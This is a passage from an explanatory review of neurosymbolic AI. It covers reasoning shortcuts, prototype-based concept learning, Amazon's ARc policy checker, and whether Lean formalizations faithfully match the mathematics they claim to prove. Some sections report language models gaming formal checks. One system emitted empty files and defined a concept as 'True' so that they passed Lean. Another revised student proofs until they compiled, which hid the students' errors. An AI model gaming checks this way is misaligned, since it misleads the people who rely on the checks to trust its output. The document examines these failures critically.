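An example with digits shows why this matters. If a network misreads a fraction *e* of all 3s as 5s, and its errors are independent, it misreads both digits in a pair of 3s with probability *e*². It then reports the sum as 10 instead of 6, which is a label error, so *e* must be small if label errors are rare. With XOR, however, a network can misread every bit without making any label errors, as the swapped reading showed.

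Wang, Tsamoura and Roth prove that, for an unambiguous rule and a small label error, the concept error is at most of the order of

(label error)^(1/*k*).

For two inputs this is a square root, so the label error has to fall to a quarter to halve the bound on the concept error. They also prove that a finite number of examples is enough if the type of network is not too complex and can fit the labels perfectly. The number needed to guarantee a concept error of *ε* grows at least in proportion to 1/*ε*ᵏ. Halving the concept error therefore takes about four times as many examples with two inputs, and about a thousand times as many with ten. These figures are probably pessimistic for sums, because misreading just one of two digits also makes the sum wrong.

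The argument relies on pairs of equal digits, which occur if the digits are independent. MNIST-EvenOdd contains no such pairs, so it can have shortcuts even though addition is unambiguous and the network may process each digit separately.

Even when a task is learnable, some concepts can be much harder to learn than others. Tsamoura and colleagues (2025) studied a rule that returns the larger of two digits. If all digits are equally common, 19 of the 100 possible pairs have the label 9 and only one has the label 0, so the network learns 9 more easily. If the developer makes all labels equally common instead, 0 becomes easier, because the label 0 means that both digits are 0.

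### Prototypes

The method that Andolfi and Giunchiglia propose changes both the training objective and the way the network assigns concepts. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, which one can think of as a point in space. The average position of a concept's labelled images is its prototype. For a new image at point *z*, the probability of concept *c* with prototype *m*_c is

*p*(*c*) = exp(−‖*z* − *m*_c‖²) / Σ exp(−‖*z* − *m*_d‖²),

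where the sum runs over all the concepts *d* that exclude one another. If the squared distance is 1 to "pedestrian" and 3 to "cyclist", and there are no other options, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The reasoning layer uses these probabilities as usual. Training with the rules then moves the points and, because the labelled images pass through the same network, the prototypes too.

Similarity to the labelled examples thus affects every correction the rules make. In one example, the rules state which animals are mammals, birds or fish, and an image of a dog lies near the prototype for "dog". The correction is about 2.0 in size for "dog", 0.3 for "cat", 0.25 for "duck" and 0.0005 for "shark". An ordinary network with the same loss would give all four a correction of about 1.0. The rules therefore mostly refine the interpretation that similarity already favours. This could reinforce an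 error if an image starts out closest to the wrong prototype.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia also prove that labelling one image per concept can reduce the number of shortcuts as much as labelling every occurrence of that concept. The proof assumes that all images of a concept lie closest to the same prototype, possibly one with the wrong name, and that different concepts have different prototypes. The result depends heavily on this assumption, which rules out merging different concepts, so the labels only have to correct the names.

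They tested the method on the two artificial tasks and on the real driving scenes of BDD-OIA. The table gives DeepProbLog's F1 scores for the concepts. "Pretrained" means that an ordinary network first learned from the same labelled images and, in the two artificial tasks, from altered copies of them as well.

| Task | Labelled images | Without labels | Pretrained | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
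| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Kand-Logic | 9 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| BDD-OIA | 126 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

On the digits, one labelled example of each was enough, and the scores were just as high with the semantic loss (0.98) and Logic Tensor Networks (0.95). The prototypes clearly used the labels better than pretraining did. On the coloured shapes, pretraining did almost as well, so the nine labels account for most of the improvement there.

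On the driving scenes, the score doubled but remained very low, and it varied so much between runs (by about 0.15 with prototypes and 0.13 without) that the gain is uncertain. Collapse fell more clearly, from 0.82 to 0.35, which means the model merged far fewer combinations of concepts.

A further experiment varied the number of driving scenes labeled only with actions. As this number grew, an ordinary model trained with the same concept labels got worse at recognizing the concepts, while the prototype model remained stable. The ordinary model got worse because each added scene strengthened the part of the training that permits shortcuts.

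The method depends on having examples of every concept. If a concept has no examples, the system places its prototype at random near the average of the others. On the coloured shapes, DeepProbLog's score fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no examples, and to 0.42 when two had none.

### Do concept labels bring back the old cost?

Avoiding concept labels is one of the main reasons for training with rules. On the digit task, the remedy requires some labels but keeps most of this advantage over a concept bottleneck model. The training set has 6,720 pairs, or 13,440 images, and a bottleneck model trained in the usual way would need a label for each image. With the rules providing the rest of the training signal, ten labels were enough, and a person can supply those in a minute. Using an ensemble's uncertainty to choose which images to label, as in the earlier test, can reduce the number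 further.

These savings come from artificial images, in which each object is easy to isolate and all examples of a concept look alike. Labelling the 126 driving scenes with 21 yes-or-no labels each, or 2,646 values, achieved little. Marconato and colleagues list four remedies that researchers have tried on these scenes, including concept supervision and prototypes, and none prevented all shortcuts. The evidence that a handful of labels is enough therefore doesn't yet extend to tasks where a wrong concept could hurt somebody.

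Part of the difficulty is the labels themselves, which in BDD-OIA record the reasons for an action rather than everything in the scene. Andolfi and Giunchiglia show two scenes with people crossing the road. Only one of them is labelled "person", because there the people made the car stop. In the other, the car stopped for a red light. A network that learned these labels perfectly would still not report every person on the road. More labels of this kind would not teach it the ordinary meaning of "person", so developers first have to decide what each concept means and instruct annotators accordingly.

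Vision-language models, which learn from large collections of captioned images, could supply concept labels much more cheaply. Marconato and colleagues expect such models to separate basic properties such as colour and shape, because matching captions to images requires it. But they cite Debole and colleagues (2025) and Wüst and colleagues (2025), who found that such models failed to identify some basic visual concepts.

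The effect of such errors depends on the remedy. With one labelled image per concept, a single wrong label puts the prototype in the wrong place, but a person can easily label so few images. Automatic labels are more useful when a task needs thousands. Random errors may then largely average out, but systematic ones do not. If the labelling model regularly misses pedestrians in the dark, the extractor learns to miss them too, and a test against labels from the same model would not reveal the problem. Developers would still need people to label some images, especially of rare and dangerous situations.

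## What is guaranteed when a language model writes the symbols?

Many recent systems reason about text instead of images. A language model translates the text into logic, and a solver or proof assistant then derives or checks the conclusions. The language model replaces the concept extractor and often also writes the rules. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) gives the example of LINC, a 2023 system that translates statements into first-order logic and passes them to a theorem prover. It is more common to put a policy into the model's prompt and let the model reason about it in words.

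Whatever the solver proves follows from the formulas it received, but nothing guarantees that the language model translated the text into those formulas correctly. Suppose a policy states, "The airline pays no refund unless it cancels the flight." This rules out refunds for flights that the airline did not cancel, so the correct translation is "refund ⇒ cancelled". A language model might write "cancelled ⇒ refund" instead.

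| Translation | Airline cancelled the flight | Airline did not cancel |
|---|---|---|
| refund ⇒ cancelled | Refund possible, not proved | Proved: no refund |
| cancelled ⇒ refund | Proved: refund | Refund possible, not proved |

Both formulas are satisfiable, and the solver makes no mistake with either. From the wrong one, it proves that every passenger on a cancelled flight gets a refund, which doesn't follow from the sentence. It also fails to rule out refunds for flights that took off as planned.

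### Amazon's policy checker

In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues describe Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), a service for companies whose chatbots answer questions about their policies. Before anyone uses the chatbot, a language model translates the policy passage by passage into variables and rules in SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers. Software then merges variables with similar meanings. A 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

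People can then vet this policy model by reading its rules in structured English, which the system generates from fixed templates so that no language model can distort them. A program also looks for unused variables and contradictory rules, and users can test the model on questions with known answers.

When the chatbot answers a customer, three language models separately translate the question and answer into a premise *P* and a conclusion *C*. A solver compares the translations by what they imply, not by their wording. The confidence in "*P* implies *C*" is the share of translations *T* for which

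*T* ⊨ (*P* ⇒ *C*) and *T* ⊭ ¬*P*.

The second condition excludes translations that rule out the premise, since these would make the implication trivially true. By default, all three translations must agree. The solver then compares the claim with the policy model *M*:

- Valid: *M* and *P* together imply *C*.
- Invalid: they imply that *C* is false.
- Satisfiable: they imply neither.
- Impossible: *M* contradicts *P*.

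The system reports separately if the translations disagree or if the text does not fit the model's vocabulary.

In one example, a park charges 50 dollars, or 75 per cent of that in the low season. Seniors get 40 per cent off but pay a 10-dollar processing fee. A chatbot tells a senior with 35.40 dollars that this isn't enough for a low-season visit. This is true if the senior pays cash, because the price with tax is 35.75 dollars. But visitors can also buy credits at 60 cents per dollar of value and use them for up to half the fee. Doing so reduces the senior discount to 25 per cent, but with 15 credits the visit costs 35.34 dollars. ARc therefore rates the answer "satisfiable" and displays both scenarios. Two versions of the language model Claude had accepted the answer as valid.

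This result depends on how one reads the policy's last sentence, "A federal tax of 10% applies to the final expense," and the solver can't determine which reading is correct. An and colleagues apply the tax to what the visitor spends, including the reduced price of the credits. If the tax applies to the full fee instead, the same purchase costs 35.94 dollars, and with the same limit on credits the chatbot was right.

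### What a soundness above 99 per cent measures

A sound verifier never certifies anything false, but An and colleagues use the word for a rate:

soundness = 1 − (answers wrongly approved as valid) / (all answers checked).

ARc's main test has 563 pairs of questions and answers, each checked three times, which gives 1,689 decisions. ARc approved a wrong answer in ten of them, so its soundness was 99.4 per cent. That figure includes decisions on correct answers, which make up two-thirds of the total and can't be wrong approvals. Of the 558 decisions on answers that should have failed, 1.8 per cent were wrong approvals. ARc gave only 179 approvals, so 5.6 per cent of its approvals were wrong.

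A checker that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100 per cent, so An and colleagues also report recall, the share of correct answers that a checker approves. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Checker | Soundness | Approvals that were right | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations must agree | 99.4 | 94.4 | 14.9 |
| ARc, one translation | 98.4 | 92.2 | 28.0 |
| Language model as judge, three votes must agree | 98.2 | 92.4 | 32.4 |
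| Language model as judge, one vote, extended reasoning | 97.1 | 92.7 | 55.0 |
| LINC | 99.9 | 98.7 | 6.6 |

The single judge with extended reasoning approved 671 answers, almost four times as many as ARc, and 7.3 per cent of its approvals were wrong. So ARc's lead in soundness comes largely from approving fewer answers. An and colleagues defend this choice because a wrongly promised refund does more harm than a delay. When ARc does not approve an answer, the chatbot can revise it or a human agent can take over. LINC was stricter still, but it gave no verdict in 696 of the 1,689 cases.

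Requiring three translations to agree reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but also reduced correct ones from 317 to 169. Agreement filters out random errors, but not a misreading that all three models share. It also doesn't catch errors in the policy model, which the solver checks all three translations against. If the policy model contains the reversed "unless" rule, the system can still wrongly approve an answer with full confidence, even when all three translations are perfect.

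ARc's explanations can help a chatbot improve its answers. On policies from six businesses, the share of answers rated valid rose from 9 to 46 per cent after three rounds of revision, but ARc itself did the rating. In a similar experiment on the main test questions, ARc approved 23.6 per cent of the answers after up to ten rounds. A panel of language-model judges rejected roughly four in ten of the approved answers. The judges often reject correct answers too, so their disagreement with ARc doesn't show which was right, but it makes the rise in approvals weaker evidence that the answers improved.

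Nearly everyone who wrote the paper works for Amazon, which sells ARc as part of its Bedrock Guardrails. The test set is not public, and nobody seems to have published an independent evaluation. An and colleagues made most of the incorrect answers by mechanically editing correct ones, for example by deleting a condition, and they acknowledge that real chatbot errors may differ.

*VERAFI* (2025) uses similar translated policies for financial questions, but it puts the formal rules into the model's prompt as guidance instead of checking the finished answer against them, so the solver's guarantee does not apply to the answer.

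### Exceptions and human review

No human vetted the policies in the main test. In a separate case study, An and colleagues translated Ryanair's refund policy. An early sentence denies refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, and a later passage lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline refused to board. The language model turned both into rules without exceptions, so for a passenger refused boarding, one rule grants the refund and the other denies it. ARc reported the case as impossible and named the two rules, so a person could add the missing exception. This check would not have found the reversed rule from the earlier example, because that rule does not contradict any other.

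After several hours of human revision, recall on this policy rose from 25.0 to 45.5 per cent, and the number of wrong approvals fell from two to none. The test included only 18 answers that should have failed, so the true rate of wrong approvals could still plausibly be as high as 15 per cent. The reviewers had also used some of the test questions during the revision, and only about a third of the questions were new.

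Some problems can't be solved from the text alone. The policy offers a refund after a delay of at least five hours, but it isn't clear whether this includes passengers who waited and then travelled, and only the airline can decide.

Human review can also be unreliable. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, studied policies that determine who may use which cloud resources. Administrators often struggle to tell whether such a policy permits exactly what they intend. On the hardest part of a user study, reviewers' accuracy rose from 39 to 93 per cent when they used a tool that describes the permitted requests in readable form.

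### Checking the steps of an argument

Language models often write out their reasoning step by step, and a solver can check these steps as well as the answer. Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026), in *NSF-CoT*, translate each step, and the facts supplied with the question, into simple logical statements. They then change the facts to estimate which ones the model relied on for each step. Each step receives three scores:

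- Groundedness: all the supplied facts together support the step.
- Validity: the facts the model relied on support it.
- Utility: the step helps to reach the answer.

Suppose a refund requires a cancelled flight and a claim made in time, and the facts include both. The step "so the customer gets a refund" is grounded. But if the model still writes that step after someone removes the fact about the claim, it probably relied on the cancellation alone, and the step is not valid in this sense.

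Pramanik and colleagues report that their method outperformed several other ways of testing reasoning on three collections of questions. They call it formal verification, but the checker combines a solver with a language model that judges whether one statement follows from another. So even if every translation is right, a high score is evidence of good reasoning, not proof of it.

In *Forethought*, Bhat, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) separate more clearly what their system guarantees from what they have only measured. Forethought helps language models carry out requests with software tools. For a request such as "search the moved report for any mention of revenue", it plans the tasks, puts them in order and finds the function and inputs for each. Ordinary code performs some of these operations, and five small language models, each trained for one operation, perform the rest. Every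 operation has a contract, a list of conditions that its output must meet.

| Stage | Guaranteed by the code | Only measured |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering the tasks | Each task comes after the tasks it depends on, according to the dependency list | The list contains the real dependencies |
| Checking prerequisites | The system detects missing values and looks them up | A value meets a condition stated in words |
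| Calling a function | No call goes out with missing inputs | The function does what the user wanted |

In the example, the code guarantees that the system does not run the search until it has a file name, but not that the name is for the right file. On separate artificial test cases, the small models produced exactly the right output 92.5 per cent of the time on average. Bhat and colleagues say that an output can satisfy its contract and still be wrong, and that they have not measured how often this happens. The contracts also cover only the plan. A larger language model writes the final response from the plan and may ignore parts of it.

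The checks still seem to matter for accuracy. The open model GPT-OSS-120B averaged 59.3 on three sets of tasks without Forethought and 77.7 with it. Removing the contracts and their control steps but keeping the small models lowered the score to 39.1, because errors passed unnoticed from one step to the next. Nearly all the figures come from single runs, and part of the gain may come from the five additional models.

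### What a proof assistant settles

Mathematics is the best case for combining language models with formal checks. Lean, a proof assistant like Agda in the cross-wind example, checks proofs written in its own language. A theorem is usually much shorter than its proof, so a mathematician who trusts Lean only has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses. For a company policy, people have to check every rule.

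Lean establishes that the proof proves the formal statement, but not that this statement means what its author intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) demonstrates the problem with the theorem "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." A faithful version requires the set *K* to be non-empty and concludes

∃*x* ∈ *K* ∀*y* ∈ *K*: *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*),

so one point *x* has a value at least as high as all the others. Leaving out "non-empty" makes the statement false, because an empty set has no such point. Reversing the order of "∃*x*" and "∀*y*" makes it trivial, because one can choose *x* = *y* each time.

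The false version has no proof, so trying to prove it would eventually arouse suspicion, but the trivial version has a very short proof that Lean accepts. The false version is closest to the English sentence, which omits the condition that the set is non-empty. Mathematicians take this condition for granted, so a faithful translator has to add it.

A file can even pass Lean's checks without containing the theorem. In the first run of an automatic system described in *Beyond Correctness* (2026), all five translations were empty files. After its developers required at least one definition, the system defined a "congruent number" as "True". Each new safeguard stopped one kind of failure, but later versions still omitted the theorem or proved only one direction of an "if and only if".

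Translation can also hide errors in the original, which *FaithformBench* (2026) calls silent correction. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts compared the translations with what the students had written, and judged them unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Often, the student had made a small slip, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix. Lean rejected the literal translation, and the language model kept revising it until it compiled, which removed the mistake the student needed to see.

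Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a short example. The claim is that

*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 ≥ 0 for *x* ≥ −1,

and the written proof factors the left side as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². This is wrong. At *x* = 0 the factored form gives −1, while the original gives 1. When they asked the language model GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it produced a proof with the correct factors, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)². Lean accepted it, which confirmed the claim but not the written proof.

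They found similar differences between a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and its version in Lean. OpenAI published both in September 2026. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. One lemma in the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The closest results in the Lean code are weaker because they need *m* + 5, and their proof uses a different series. Elsewhere, both a bound and the argument for it differ.

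Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem and do not claim that the paper is wrong, but they say the paper's own argument still needs ordinary peer review. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. Bastounis and colleagues also present a theorem that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. The theorem concerns the worst case and does not indicate how often translations fail.

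### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from a test with about 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI warned that results without a Lean version may contain errors. About 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

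Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised another fourteen. The error invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean would normally expose such a mistake, unless the translation into Lean silently corrected it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable. He worries mainly about the proofs without a Lean version, some of which may contain serious errors.

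For the results with a Lean version, readers still need to compare the formal statement with the theorem in the manuscript. This is enough if they only want to know whether the theorem is true. To rely on the manuscript's intermediate results, they also need to compare those with the Lean code, as the Navier–Stokes case showed.

### Mistranslations and reasoning shortcuts

Mistranslations and reasoning shortcuts are both failures of grounding, in which formal symbols do not mean what people take them to mean. A shortcut arises when the training labels do not determine what the concepts mean. A language model, however, has already learned from large amounts of text how people use "refund" and "cancelled", so its mistranslations are more likely to come from reversing the relation between them, overlooking an exception on a later page or resolving an ambiguity in a way the author did not intend.

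Mistranslations of rules are often easier to detect than shortcuts, since they can cause wrong answers to ordinary questions. One test question about a flight that took off as planned would expose the reversed "unless" rule, because the solver would fail to prove that the airline owes no refund. But somebody has to think of the question and know the right answer.

The two failures become more alike when a system treats a successful check as proof of a good translation. The student's missing transpose disappeared because the program only needed code that compiled, just as a driving network trained on "stop" and "go" only needs concepts that lead to the right action. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) goes further and uses formal verification results as rewards for training a translator. It also converts each sentence into an intermediate form, and the final step from that form into logic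 preserves the structure by design. A formula can still pass a formal check and express the wrong requirement. If the reward measures only whether formulas pass, the translator also needs examples that people have translated correctly, much as a concept extractor needs concept labels.
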